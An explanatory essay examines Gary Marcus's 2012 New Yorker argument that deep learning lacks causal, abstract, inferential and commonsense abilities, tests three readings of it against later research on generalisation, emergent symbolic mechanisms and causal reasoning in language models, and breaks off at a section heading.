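# Gary Marcus's 2012 New Yorker critique of deep learning

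## What Marcus argued in November 2012

On 25 November 2012 *The New Yorker* published "Is 'Deep Learning' a Revolution in Artificial Intelligence?", an essay by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University. Deep learning is a way of training computer programs on examples, and in the preceding months it had produced unusually good results in recognising images and speech. Marcus thought the results were real and useful, but he also thought deep learning was only one part of what an intelligent machine would need, because it did not yet have a good way to handle causal relations, abstract ideas such as "sibling", logical inference, or knowledge of what objects are and what they are for. He reprinted the central passage in a 2018 *Nautilus* essay, "Why Robot Brains Need Symbols", and added that he stood by it.

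### Neural networks and the ImageNet contest

A neural network is a program made of simple, connected units. Each connection has a number, called its weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. A unit multiplies each number it receives by the weight of the connection it came along, adds up the products, and passes on a result. In many networks, that result is the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. The units are arranged in layers. An input layer holds the raw data, such as the colour values of the pixels in a photograph, an output layer gives the answer, and the layers in between are called "hidden". Deep learning means training neural networks that have many layers.

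No programmer chooses the weights. They start as small random numbers, and training adjusts them. Suppose a person has labelled a photograph "leopard" and the network gives that label a probability of only 5%. An algorithm called backpropagation takes the gap between this output and the right one and works backwards through the layers, calculating for every weight how the error would change if that weight were slightly larger. Each weight then moves a small step in whichever direction reduces the error. Leaving refinements aside, the rule for a single weight *w* is

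new *w* = old *w* − ε × ∂E/∂w

where E is the error, ∂E/∂w is the rate at which the error changes as the weight changes, and ε sets the size of the step. After a great many such steps the network tends to give the right label for its training pictures and, if all goes well, for new pictures that resemble them.

Neural networks were not new in 2012. Frank Rosenblatt, a researcher at Cornell, built simple ones in the late 1950s, but most AI researchers had given up on the approach by the early 1970s, according to *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025), a short history for the Computer History Museum. Geoffrey Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams revived it in 1986 by showing that backpropagation could train several layers at once. Even then, neural networks did not consistently beat other methods. They needed far more examples, which eventually came from the web, and far more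 computing power, which came from graphics chips.

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) described a neural network they built at the University of Toronto in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. ImageNet is a collection of more than 15 million photographs that online workers had sorted into roughly 22,000 categories. An annual contest used about 1.2 million of them, in 1,000 categories, for training. The Toronto network had eight layers of adjustable weights, 650,000 units and 60 million adjustable numbers. Training took five to six days on two graphics cards, which Hsu reports were in Krizhevsky's bedroom at his parents' house. The contest allowed a program five guesses per picture and counted an error only if all five were wrong. A variant of the network had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

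The result mattered partly because of the size of that gap and partly because most specialists had expected the method to fail. They believed that engineers had to design a vision system by hand, using a detailed understanding of the task. In a prologue written about four years later, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton recalled that a leading conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design such a system. They concluded that, with enough data and computation, learning beats programming on complicated tasks that require combining many noisy cues. Recognising a leopard is such a task. Marcus had doubts about a different kind of task, such as working out that two people are siblings because they have the same parents.

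### The article Marcus was answering

On 23 November, two days before Marcus's essay, *The New York Times* put deep learning on its front page. Markoff (2012), in *Scientists See Promise in Deep-Learning Programs*, reported several results, though not the Toronto team's ImageNet win. A Swiss program had identified 99.46% of the pictures in a set of German traffic signs, against 99.22% for the best of 32 human participants. Jeff Dean of Google and Andrew Ng of Stanford had used 16,000 computers to sort 14 million pictures into 20,000 kinds of object. Their accuracy was only 15.8%, but that was 70% better than the best earlier system. At a lecture in Tianjin, Microsoft's Richard Rashid had spoken in English while a computer transcribed him, translated his sentences into Mandarin and spoke them in an imitation of his voice. The transcription got one word in seven or eight wrong, compared with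 one in four or five for earlier software.

Hinton's students had also won a contest, sponsored by the drug company Merck, to predict which molecules would make effective drugs. This is probably the hardest result for a sceptic to dismiss, because the students entered at the last minute, had a fairly small set of data, and gave their software no specific knowledge of how the molecules bind to their targets. Still, as with the traffic signs, the task was to find a pattern in examples and apply it to new examples of the same kind.

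Markoff reminded readers that some computer scientists in the 1960s had thought a workable artificial intelligence was ten years off, and that a wave of AI companies had collapsed in the 1980s. But he also wrote that the advances offered the promise of machines that converse with people, drive cars and work in factories. He gave the last word to Hinton, who said of deep learning that "it scales beautifully" and that one just had to "keep making it bigger and faster" for it to get better. The Toronto paper contains the same forecast, stating that all its experiments suggested faster chips and bigger datasets would be enough to improve the results.

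Marcus had studied the human mind at MIT under the psychologist Steven Pinker, and the two had criticised an earlier generation of neural networks as models of how people learn language. In his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he argued that human thought depends on symbol manipulation, which means applying explicit rules to symbols, as in algebra, logic and ordinary software. Symbol manipulation relies centrally on variable binding, which means attaching a particular value to a placeholder. For example, someone who knows that x = y + 2 can set y to any number and get the right x without having seen that case before.

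### The argument and its hedges

The part of the 2012 essay that Marcus has reprinted is one paragraph and a sentence of praise. When Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, quoted it again, he joined the main claim to the four gaps with the word "because", so it is fair to lay the passage out as premises and a conclusion:

1. Deep learning is important work and has immediate practical uses.
2. Its techniques "lack ways of representing causal relationships", such as the relation between a disease and its symptoms.
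3. They are "likely to face challenges in acquiring abstract ideas" like "sibling" or "identical to".
4. They have "no obvious ways of performing logical inferences".
5. They are "still a long way from integrating abstract knowledge", for example about what an object is, what it is for and how people typically use it.
6. The most powerful AI systems use such techniques as "just one element in a very complicated ensemble", alongside tools that range from Bayesian inference (a statistical method for revising probabilities as evidence comes in) to deductive reasoning.
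7. So deep learning is "only part of the larger challenge of building intelligent machines".

The argument also depends on an unstated premise, which few people would dispute, that an intelligent machine must have the four abilities. The weaker step is from what deep learning lacked in 2012 to what it would lack later. The sixth premise adds little support for that step, because the fact that the best systems of the day combined many techniques shows only that engineers had not yet managed with fewer. Computer vision had also relied on carefully hand-designed systems until the autumn of 2012, when a network that learned its own features from examples won by eleven percentage points.

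Marcus was careful about how much he asserted. Only the claim about causes is flat: the techniques "lack ways" of representing them. With logical inference he said that there were no *obvious* ways, which leaves room for a way that nobody had spotted. With abstract ideas he predicted difficulty, and only as likely; he did not predict failure. Being "still a long way" from using knowledge about objects is compatible with being on the right road. In 2018 Marcus himself called the essay "somewhat pessimistic" and described its main claim as a conjecture. (He also wrote there that he had anticipated deep learning "approaching a wall", which is a stronger image than anything in the paragraph he reprinted.)

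In the essay, as quoted by Marcus (2022) in *How New are Yann LeCun's "New" Ideas?*, he compared Hinton's achievement to an improved ladder, which is welcome but "doesn't necessarily get you to the moon." Read alongside Hinton's remark about scaling, the comparison implies that scaling can make a method better at what it already does and still leave it unsuited to the larger goal. The word "necessarily" again hedges the claim.

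### Three readings

Marcus's words can be read as any of three claims, each stronger than the last, and evidence can refute one without affecting another.

On the modest reading, he claimed that the neural networks of 2012 lacked the four abilities. The passage's use of the present tense supports this reading. Only a network from that time with one of the abilities would refute the claim. The Toronto network was typical of the period. Its output was a list of 1,000 probabilities, one for each category, so it could label a leopard but could not express that one thing causes another or that a conclusion follows from its premises. This modest claim is almost certainly true. It is also not very contentious, since neither Markoff nor anyone he quoted had said otherwise.

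The middle reading is that deep learning alone will not supply the four abilities, however far anyone develops it. The real disagreement is over this claim, although Hinton's remark does not quite contradict it, since he said that bigger networks would get better without saying at what. The phrase "only part of the larger challenge" and the line about the ladder support this reading, while the hedges count against it. On balance, Marcus seems to have believed the claim but stopped just short of asserting it.

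A neural network would count against the middle reading if it acquired the abilities through training and used them reliably, including on cases unlike its training examples. Unfamiliar cases matter because, as Marcus accepts, a deep network with unlimited data could in principle represent any finite pairing of inputs with outputs, so good answers to familiar questions prove little. The word "alone" also matters, because if a network succeeds by passing a sum to a calculator, or a proof to a program that checks logic, its success shows less about what deep learning can do unaided.

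Evidence for the middle reading is harder to find, because any failure by the networks of a given year fits "not yet" as well as "never". A mathematical proof that deep learning has the relevant limits would settle the matter. Marcus conceded in Nautilus that nobody had one, and based his argument on the failures researchers had observed so far.

On the strong reading, Marcus also argued that engineers must build explicit symbol manipulation into the network or attach it. The 2012 passage gives this reading little support. In it, Marcus listed deductive reasoning alongside Bayesian inference when describing existing systems, but he did not say that future systems would have to include it. The strong reading comes from his wider work. *The Algebraic Mind* supplies the theory behind it, and in Nautilus he called outright for hybrid systems, which combine neural networks with symbol manipulation: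 "Symbols won't cut it on their own, and deep learning won't either."

A network that gained the four abilities from training alone would refute both the strong and the middle readings. A system that gained them from some addition other than symbols would refute the strong reading but not the middle one. Showing that engineers built something into a network is not enough to support the strong reading. The Toronto team wired the first five layers of their network so that a detector for a visual pattern works the same way wherever the pattern appears in the picture. This prior knowledge about images helped a great deal, but it is not symbol manipulation. The best evidence for the strong reading would be a direct comparison in which a system with a symbolic part has one of the abilities and an otherwise similar network, with as much training, does not.

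In *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus distinguished networks whose workings map onto operations on variables from networks that have no counterpart to such operations. He argued that the ones that succeeded in capturing the facts about human language were of the first kind. So if a network learned something equivalent to variable binding on its own, he could say that symbols had turned out to be necessary after all. He would have a point about how the network works, but the strong reading of his claim, that engineers must build symbols in, would still be false.

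At least in the passage he has reprinted, Marcus gave no date by which deep learning would fail at anything, and named no test or score that would count as having one of the abilities. "Still a long way" would have been reasonable to write in 2012 whether those abilities were eight years away or eighty. Anyone who wants to check the essay against later events has to choose their own test for each ability.

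## Abstract relations and logical inference

Marcus published a test for abstract relations in 1998, though he did not name a test for any of the four abilities in 2012. The 1998 test is small enough to work through by hand, and it shows what he thought was hard about ideas like "sibling" and "identical to".

### Why "sibling" is hard to learn from examples

A network that recognises leopards relies on the resemblance between new photographs and old ones. Resemblance doesn't help with a relation such as "identical to". The number 9 is identical to 9, and a word nobody has ever heard is identical to itself, but these two pairs have nothing in common except the relation. Similarly, if x is the sibling of y, then y is the sibling of x, whoever x and y are. To apply that rule to people it has not encountered before, a system needs variable binding or something equivalent, with a placeholder that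 can take a new value and an operation that treats every value alike.

In 2018, Marcus gave the example of a "schmister", defined as a sister over the age of 10 but under the age of 21. Anyone who hears this definition can immediately say whether they have a schmister and whether their best friend has one, and can work out that their parents probably no longer do. Marcus objected that deep learning had no mechanism for learning an abstraction from a verbal definition. That was true of image classifiers, which cannot take in a definition at all, but it does not describe large language models well. These are neural networks trained to predict text, usually with further training to follow instructions and to reason. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) point out in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that these models can pick up a new task from a few examples in the text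 a user gives them.

Marcus's deeper worry was about extrapolation, which means giving right answers for cases outside the range of the training examples. He agreed that networks are good at interpolation, or filling in between known examples. In 1998 he had defined the boundary between the two by treating each case as a list of features. A new case is inside the "training space" if every one of its feature values appeared somewhere in training, even if the combination is new, and outside it otherwise.

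### The copying experiment

In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998), Marcus trained a network with ten input units, ten hidden units and ten output units to copy ten-digit binary numbers. When he trained it on all 1,024 of them, it learned the task easily. When he trained it only on the even numbers, which end in 0 in binary, it failed on the odd ones, copying the other digits but giving 0 for the last. Changing the number of hidden units or layers, the size of the learning steps or the order of the examples made no difference.

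*Relations between Variables*, a chapter of *The Algebraic Mind* (Marcus, 2003), uses a four-digit version that is easier to follow. The training examples are 1010 → 1010, 0100 → 0100, 1110 → 1110 and 0000 → 0000. Given 1111, people respond with 1111, but the network generally outputs 1110.

The reason lies in the rule that adjusts the weights. In the networks Marcus used, the change in the weight of a connection from unit *a* to output unit *j* is

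change in *w* = ε × (target*ⱼ* − output*ⱼ*) × output*ⱼ* × (1 − output*ⱼ*) × activity*ₐ*

where ε again sets the size of the step. The formula mentions one output unit, *j*, and no other. The output unit for the last digit has a target of 0 in every training example, so every adjustment pushes it towards 0, and whatever the other three output units learn about copying has no bearing on it. The last *input* unit has an activity of 0 in every example, which makes the whole product 0, so the weights leading out of it never move from their random starting values. Then 1111 arrives. The last input unit switches on for the first time, its connections carry nothing the network has learned, and the last output unit has learned to stay off.

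The output units share the hidden units, so they can influence one another indirectly. But each output unit has to learn its own connections from the hidden units, and Marcus argued that the copying rule fails to generalize at this step.

In a variant, Marcus gave the network an extra input that specified whether to copy a number or invert it, turning each 1 into a 0 and each 0 into a 1. He trained it to invert all sixteen four-digit binary numbers, so the last output unit was often trained to produce a 1, but he trained it to copy only the even numbers. The network still could not copy 1111, so its failure was not just due to never having used the last unit.

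Marcus conceded that 1110 is a reasonable induction, since the last digit of the output was never 1 in training. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) adds that inputs and outputs are separate spaces, so there need not be a single, unambiguous way to "copy" one to the other. People see four columns and assume that all four work alike, but the network has no information that its fourth input goes with its fourth output. The experiment therefore shows that people bring a useful assumption to the task that this kind of network neither has nor learns from the examples, rather than that the network made a logical error.

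The "sibling" example in the 2012 essay very probably comes from the same work. In 1986 Hinton had trained a network on family relationships, such as who is whose mother. After training on 100 of the 104 facts, the network got three of the remaining four right in one run and all four in another. But those four facts were about people who also appeared in the training facts. Each person had a separate unit, so anyone new fell outside the training space. Marcus argued that Hinton's network, unlike a person, could not infer from "the sibling of Cain is Abel" that the sibling of Abel is Cain.

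### Recoding the digits and sharing the connections

When Marcus revived the copying task in 2018, many readers ridiculed it. Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues (2018), in *Extrapolation in NLP*, showed that it was easy to solve. They used five-digit numbers and a plain network with no hidden layer, which had a squared error of 0.99 on the odd numbers. Each of four changes to the network reduced the error to below 0.0001.

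In one change, Mitchell and colleagues fed in the digit 1 as the number 0 and the digit 0 as the number 1, so the last input was active throughout training and its connection could learn. They called this "at best a cheap hack", because it works only when a single digit never varies. A more serious change was to use a convolutional network, the type that won the ImageNet contest. It slides one small set of weights along the number, so anything it learns about copying the first digit also applies to the last. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) reports a broader dependence on encoding. Ordinary deep networks cannot extend "identical to" to new symbols when each symbol has its own unit, but they partly succeed when each symbol is spread over several units.

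Critics of Marcus's drafts had made similar suggestions, and he answered them in the 1998 paper. He argued that a device that copies a number one digit at a time is running a small program with a variable: for each digit X, copy X. If a network succeeds only because somebody picked the right encoding, the encoding explains the success. That seems right for the convolutional network, since an engineer supplied the assumption that all positions work alike. But the Toronto network shared its weights in the same way, and calling that symbol manipulation stretches the term.

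Mitchell and colleagues described the problem as "endemic throughout machine learning" and found it in a network that judges whether one sentence contradicts another. "Contradicts" is symmetric, like "sibling", so if A contradicts B then B must contradict A. The network recognised 85.9% of the contradictions in a test set, but only 78.1% when the researchers swapped the two sentences in each pair. A version with the symmetry built in scored about 85% in either order.

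So by 2018 Marcus had a good case that ordinary networks did not learn such rules from ordinary training. It was not yet known whether a different kind of training could supply what the engineers had been adding by hand.

### New combinations of familiar words

Lake and Baroni (2018), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested networks on a task closer to language. They invented about 20,000 simple commands, each of which a network had to turn into a sequence of actions, so that "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. When they trained networks on a random 80% of the commands, the best one got 99.8% of the rest right. In another test, the training commands included "jump" only on its own, but used other verbs in every kind of phrase, such as "walk twice" and "run and look". The best network then got only 1.2% of the longer commands containing "jump" right. A person who understands "jump" and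 "walk twice" would almost certainly understand "jump twice". Marcus reasonably cited an early version of this work as support for his earlier pessimism.

Five years later, the same two researchers largely reversed the result. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, published in *Nature* in 2023, Lake and Baroni used a standard transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, but trained it differently, on a long series of small puzzles that each had their own made-up words and rules for combining them. Because the meanings changed with each puzzle, the network could not rely on memorising them and had to learn how to work out meanings from a few examples and put them together. On new puzzles, the network gave the answer that the rules required 82.4% of the time, compared with 80.7% for 25 human participants, and it made some of the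 same mistakes that people make. Griffiths and colleagues, who include Lake, argue that a network trained in this way matches human behaviour better than a purely symbolic model, because people do not follow the rules perfectly.

This result counts against the strong reading, that engineers must build in or attach explicit symbol manipulation, because Lake and Baroni added no symbolic part to the network, although they did design its practice. It counts less against the middle reading, that deep learning alone will never be enough, because the network still failed to extrapolate to sequences longer than those in its practice and to new sentence structures.

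### Alice's brother and the Mathematical Olympiad

*Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun et al., 2024) tested large language models on the concept "sibling" with questions such as "Alice has three brothers and six sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have?" The answer is seven, because Alice is one of them. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, was right roughly two times in three. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus was right less than half the time, and many other models were almost never right. Success rates also varied widely when only the numbers changed. That is probably the more damaging finding, since a system that binds values to variables should do equally well whether Alice has three brothers or four.

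Twelve years after the essay, leading models could still make mistakes with one of its two examples of an abstract idea. But the test dates from mid-2024, just before AI companies began to release models trained to reason at length before answering, so it is poor evidence about the systems of late 2026.

The evidence on logical inference is much more one-sided. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental model had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Each model solved five of the six problems within the contestants' time limit, scoring 35 out of 42 points. The problems are new every year and require full proofs, so a model cannot get far by recalling answers.

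Both models wrote their proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI said that its model had no tools or internet access, and Google said that its model worked in natural language throughout. In 2024, Google's systems had scored 28 points using Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs, with a program that checks every step. People had to translate the problems into formal language first. Lean is a clear case of symbol manipulation attached to a model, and a year later both companies' models scored higher in the exam without it.

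The comparison is not controlled, since the 2025 models were also newer and better in other ways. The announcements were also about what the models used during the exam, and symbolic checkers may have helped in training. A defender of the strong reading could add, correctly, that a model writing out a proof is manipulating symbols on the page, as a student does. But no part of the system forced those symbols to obey the rules of logic, so the network had to have learned to follow them. In 2012 Marcus wrote that deep learning had "no obvious ways" of performing logical inferences. He was right that the way was not obvious, but after the Olympiad results it is hard to maintain that the ability is missing.

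### Symbols that nobody built in

None of this settles how the networks do it, which matters because Marcus's theory was always about mechanisms. He called networks that use units and weights to carry out symbol manipulation "implementational", and networks that do without it "eliminative". Correct answers alone don't show which class a network belongs to. Marcus proposed looking for a systematic match between the network and a symbolic procedure, in both their predictions and their intermediate states.

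Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for that kind of match in Llama3-70B, a language model from Meta. They used a task that Marcus had made famous. In 1999, he and his colleagues played seven-month-old infants strings of syllables with the pattern ABA, such as "ga na ga", or ABB, and found that the infants could tell the patterns apart even in syllables they had not heard before. Yang and colleagues gave Llama two examples of one of the patterns and the first two words of a third. The words were random, so associations between particular words were no help. Llama supplied the right final word 95% of the time.

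They then traced the work to three groups of "attention heads", the parts of a transformer that let one position in a text draw on information from others:

- Heads in the early layers respond to which words in an example are the same, and mark the last word as an A or a B, largely regardless of what the word is.
- Heads in the middle layers use the sequence of As and Bs in the earlier examples to predict whether an A or a B comes next.
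- Heads in the late layers look up which word is currently playing that part, and the model produces it.

The last step is very close to looking up the value of a variable. To check that the heads carried out these steps, the researchers took two inputs in which the same word had different roles, and copied the heads' activity from one into the other. The model's answer shifted as if the pattern had changed. When they switched off the most important heads in any of the three groups, the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. Switching off the least important heads in the same layers had no such effect until almost all of them were off.

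By Marcus's own test, this part of Llama is a fair example of an implementational network. That partly supports his position, and Yang and colleagues say their results can be seen as vindicating the old claim that abstract thought needs symbol processing *of some form*. But Marcus had also concluded in 1998 that only a system "innately endowed" with symbolic machinery could extend universal rules to new cases. Llama developed these heads while learning to predict text, without anyone building them in. This counts heavily against the strong reading, and it counts against the middle reading too, at least for simple patterns like these.

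In *Deep Learning for AI*, their Turing Award lecture, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton said they wanted neural networks that could manipulate abstract variables while still working with lists of numbers. Marcus wanted machines with the same ability, so the old dispute looks narrower than it once did. The two sides disagreed about whether learning could produce that ability.

The strong reading might still hold if engineers did build in the crucial part, since the transformer's design already includes ways to compare words and fetch information from elsewhere in the text. Yang and colleagues raised this possibility themselves. Li and Webb (2026) tested it in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* by training small networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns. They measured how often a network switched to the other pattern's answer when they swapped its internal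 marker for A with its marker for B. A high rate means the network relies on an abstract marker rather than on particular words.

The rate depended much more on the variety of the training data than on the design of the network. It was close to zero with 200 different training examples and 100% with 100,000. With a vocabulary of 100 words, it was 5% when there were two patterns to learn and 95% when there were ten. When Li and Webb removed several of the transformer's special features one at a time, the rate stayed at about 90% or higher. A plain layered network with no attention heads, much more similar to the one Marcus had used in 1998, reached 100% in all five runs.

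This does not overturn the copying experiment. Li and Webb's plain network used the same list of numbers for a word whether it appeared in the input or the answer, while Marcus's network had no such link between its input and output digits. Their test words had also all appeared in training. Their closest test to his kind of extrapolation used networks trained on words that appeared only as A or only as B, and then swapped the roles. The plain network did badly on this test with 100 words but made no errors with 10,000. Marcus had argued that more examples of the same kind would not help, and he was right about his network. But when a network uses the same representation for a word in the input and the answer, enough variety in training can do what he thought only built-in machinery could.

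There is some evidence that this goes beyond toy patterns. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, studied seven large language models as well as small networks of three types. They started from a puzzle about word order. If a network represented a sentence simply by adding up the lists of numbers for its words, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would come out the same. One solution, which their co-author Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990, is to multiply the numbers for each word by numbers for its role, such as subject or object, before adding:

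sentence = W × (word₁ ⊗ role₁ + word₂ ⊗ role₂ + …) + b

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other, and W and b stretch and shift the result. When McCoy and colleagues replaced a network's own representations with ones calculated from this formula, its behaviour hardly changed. They could also edit a representation by hand. When they moved "clever" from the subject's adjective to the object's in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the model behaved as if its input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

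In *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus accepted Smolensky's formula as a way of binding a value to a variable, but noted that it does not by itself apply any operation to the variable once bound. The same caution applies to these findings. They show binding in a wide range of networks, but the best evidence for a complete procedure, from binding to answer, still comes from simple patterns like ABA. Even there the match is approximate, because the heads that mark a word as A or B in Llama also keep some trace of which word it was. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may be why language models, like people, sometimes reason better about some subjects than others when the logic is the same.

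## Cause and effect, and knowledge of everyday objects

Marcus stated only one of the four gaps, causal relations, without a hedge. His example, the relation between a disease and its symptoms, is a good one because a system can predict the disease from the symptoms very well without representing which causes which.

### Flu, fever and a drug

Two things are correlated if learning about one changes the probability of the other. X *causes* Y if changing X, while leaving everything else alone, would change Y. Suppose that 100 people in a town of 10,000 have flu, and that fever is common among them and rare among everyone else:

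| | Fever | No fever | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flu | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No flu | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

A person with a fever has a 15.4% chance (90/585) of having flu, while a person without one has a 0.1% chance (10/9,415). A neural network trained on the town's medical records could learn both probabilities, and they would be useful to a doctor.

Now give everyone a drug that removes fever but leaves flu untouched. A hundred people still have flu, so the true rate is 1%. But nobody has a fever any more, and a system that knows only the correlation now gives each person a 0.1% chance of having flu. In the notation of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the mathematics of causation,

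P(flu | no fever) = 0.1%, but P(flu | do(no fever)) = 1%

where "do" marks something that somebody has brought about and not just observed.

A vaccine that prevented all 100 flu cases, by contrast, would cut the number of fevers from 585 to about 500, assuming that those 100 people then had fevers at the same 5% rate as everyone else. So flu causes fever and fever does not cause flu. Nobody could work that out from the table alone, even if it covered ten million people, because the same data would fit a world in which fever caused flu.

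Marcus gave a similar example in 2018. Height and vocabulary are correlated across the population because children grow taller as they learn more words. A deep learning system can easily learn this correlation, he wrote, but it has no built-in way to represent that growing taller does not cause children to learn words.

### Whether text can teach causes

Large language models learn from text rather than from tables of patients. Text is full of statements about what causes what, and researchers disagree about how much that helps.

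In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argued that language models only repeat such statements. One of their examples is that air gets colder as altitude increases. A scientist could infer this from measurements taken in many cities and mountain ranges, but a language model can get it from Wikipedia. Zečević and colleagues think that only the scientist's route counts as "understanding". They add that a model trained on text also picks up false causal claims, which would explain why such models are right on some causal questions and wrong on others.

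A theorem seems to support them. It shows that observations of a system, however many, do not in general determine what would happen if somebody intervened in it, unless one adds assumptions about causes. Bigger networks and more data might still be enough, because text can contain the missing assumptions, as Zečević and colleagues themselves point out. People have already run the experiments and written down the results.

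The opposing argument starts from the same loophole. A medical textbook records that fever-reducing drugs do not cure flu, and a model that has learned this can give the right answer about the town of 10,000. Most people also know this secondhand, since very few have tested it. If knowledge drawn from other people's experiments did not count for a model, most human knowledge of medicine would not count either.

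This reply seems right, but it only covers causes that somebody has written about. A test can distinguish reasoning from repetition when nobody has written about the causes involved, so the informative tests use invented systems.

### Tests on invented systems

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, built a test called Corr2Cause in which variables are identified only by letters. Each question lists which of two to six variables are correlated or independent and asks whether some causal claim follows. For example, suppose that A correlates with C, B correlates with C, A is independent of B, and there are no other variables. Then A and B must both be causes of C, because any other causal arrangement would make A and B correlate. If A and B are instead independent only among cases with the same value of C, the claim "A causes C" doesn't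 follow, because A might cause C and C cause B, or C might cause both A and B.

The right answer to about five questions in six is "no", so a program that always says "no" looks accurate. Jin and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which combines precision (how many of a model's "yes" answers are right) with recall (how many of the true "yes" cases it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

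Always saying "no" scores 0, and guessing at random scores 20.4 out of 100. GPT-4 scored 29.1, and the best of the 17 models scored 33.4. Further training on about 206,000 examples raised one model's score to 94.7, but the score fell to 55.5 when the researchers reworded the claims. Another model's score fell from 85.5 to 47.0 when they changed the letters, so that A became Z and B became Y. This is close to the failure Marcus had been describing since 1998.

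Models trained to reason at length did much better. In *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025) gave OpenAI's o3-mini no extra training, but their prompt set out a standard method for the task: connect every pair of variables, remove the connections that the listed independences rule out, work out the direction of as many arrows as possible, and check the claim against what is left. o3-mini scored 66.3 with the whole method in one prompt, and 83.8 when the researchers split it into four prompts and used a small program to tidy up the output in between. Although the model was given the method, carrying it out on unfamiliar variables is causal reasoning on any ordinary definition, and no neural network could do it in 2012.

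In 2026 there was also an attempt at the kind of mathematical proof that Marcus admitted he lacked. Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, proved a limit on how strongly a certain kind of model can prefer a right causal answer to a wrong one:

preference ≤ B × κ × √(2δ)

Here δ measures how different the two answers look to the model, B caps the size of its learned weights, and κ is a constant. As the number of variables grows, the right and wrong answers look more alike, so δ and the preference both shrink towards zero.

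The theorem is much narrower than the title suggests. It assumes that training barely changes the model's internal features, so it doesn't cover the kind of training that gave Llama its heads for marking words as A or B. Roy and Parbhoo's main example is also odd. It compares a chain, in which A causes C and C causes B, with a fork, in which C causes both A and B, but the two produce exactly the same pattern of correlations, so no reasoner could tell them apart on that evidence.

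Roy and Parbhoo's remedy is more interesting for Marcus's case. A language model answered only small questions, such as whether B would change if someone set the value of A, while ordinary code kept a probability for each possible arrangement of causes and updated it after every answer. Without extra training, this hybrid system matched a fine-tuned model that scored 92. But Roy and Parbhoo compared it with GPT-4's old score of 29.1, although some of the models in their system were much newer, and they report a test set of 7,524 questions, whereas Jin and colleagues used 1,162. So it is not the controlled comparison needed to support the strong reading.

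High scores on a public test can also mislead. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) examined CLadder, a widely used program that generates yes-or-no questions about causes that include probabilities. Current reasoning models regularly answer more than 90% of them correctly. The researchers deleted the part of each question that describes which variables affect which, without which the causal question has no definite answer. The scores of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When the researchers also removed the probabilities, so that nobody could calculate an answer, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. On one question, removing the word "hard" from "hard-working" changed GPT-5.2's answers from always right to almost always wrong.

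The likely explanation is that the generator leaves patterns in its questions and that the models learned them from copies of the data online. A simple statistical classifier that does not model causation got 87%. Deleting the causal structure does not prove that a model ignores it when it is present, since the patterns make guessing easy. But on CounterBench, a separate test with similar questions and abstract names, the leading models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, no better than chance. These scores seem to conflict with o3-mini's 83.8 on Corr2Cause. One difference is that Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar spelled out the method, and models may follow a causal method more reliably than they apply one unprompted. Corr2Cause has also been public since 2023, so models may have learned from copies of its questions too.

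*ACED* (2026), by Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, tests whether language models can design experiments to find the cause of a problem. The model is given a simulated system, such as a greenhouse, data centre or hospital ward, whose output has dropped. It has 15 experiments to find out why and recommend a fix. Of about 25 controls, a few act on the real cause. Others are "symptom relievers", which improve the outcome without affecting the cause, much as a drug lowers a fever. The controls have realistic names, but the researchers assigned their causal roles at random, so the model can't rely on memorised textbook knowledge.

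To pass, a model had to recover at least 90% of the possible improvement and give a mostly correct account of the causes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 43% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 17%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro less than 4%. The models were bad at choosing what to test, finding the right dose, and combining fixes, though those that happened to test a working fix almost always recommended it. Confusing causes with correlations was not the main problem. In the systems most like the fever example, where one control moves the reported outcome but not the true one, GPT-6 Astra found a working fix 78% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 72%. Those rates fell to 6% and 2% in systems where two independent causes each explained part of the loss. (GPT-6 Astra's figures rest on only six systems of each type, run three times.)

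In a companion test, the models are told which causal effect to investigate. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got all 50 of the simpler questions right, but GPT-6 Astra, the best at repairs, got only 62%, so skill at one causal task evidently doesn't guarantee skill at another. The models could run Python code on their data, so neither test measures a neural network working entirely alone. Even so, an AI system with no way to represent causes could hardly have repaired as many systems in the repair test as GPT-6 Astra did.

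### Diagnosis

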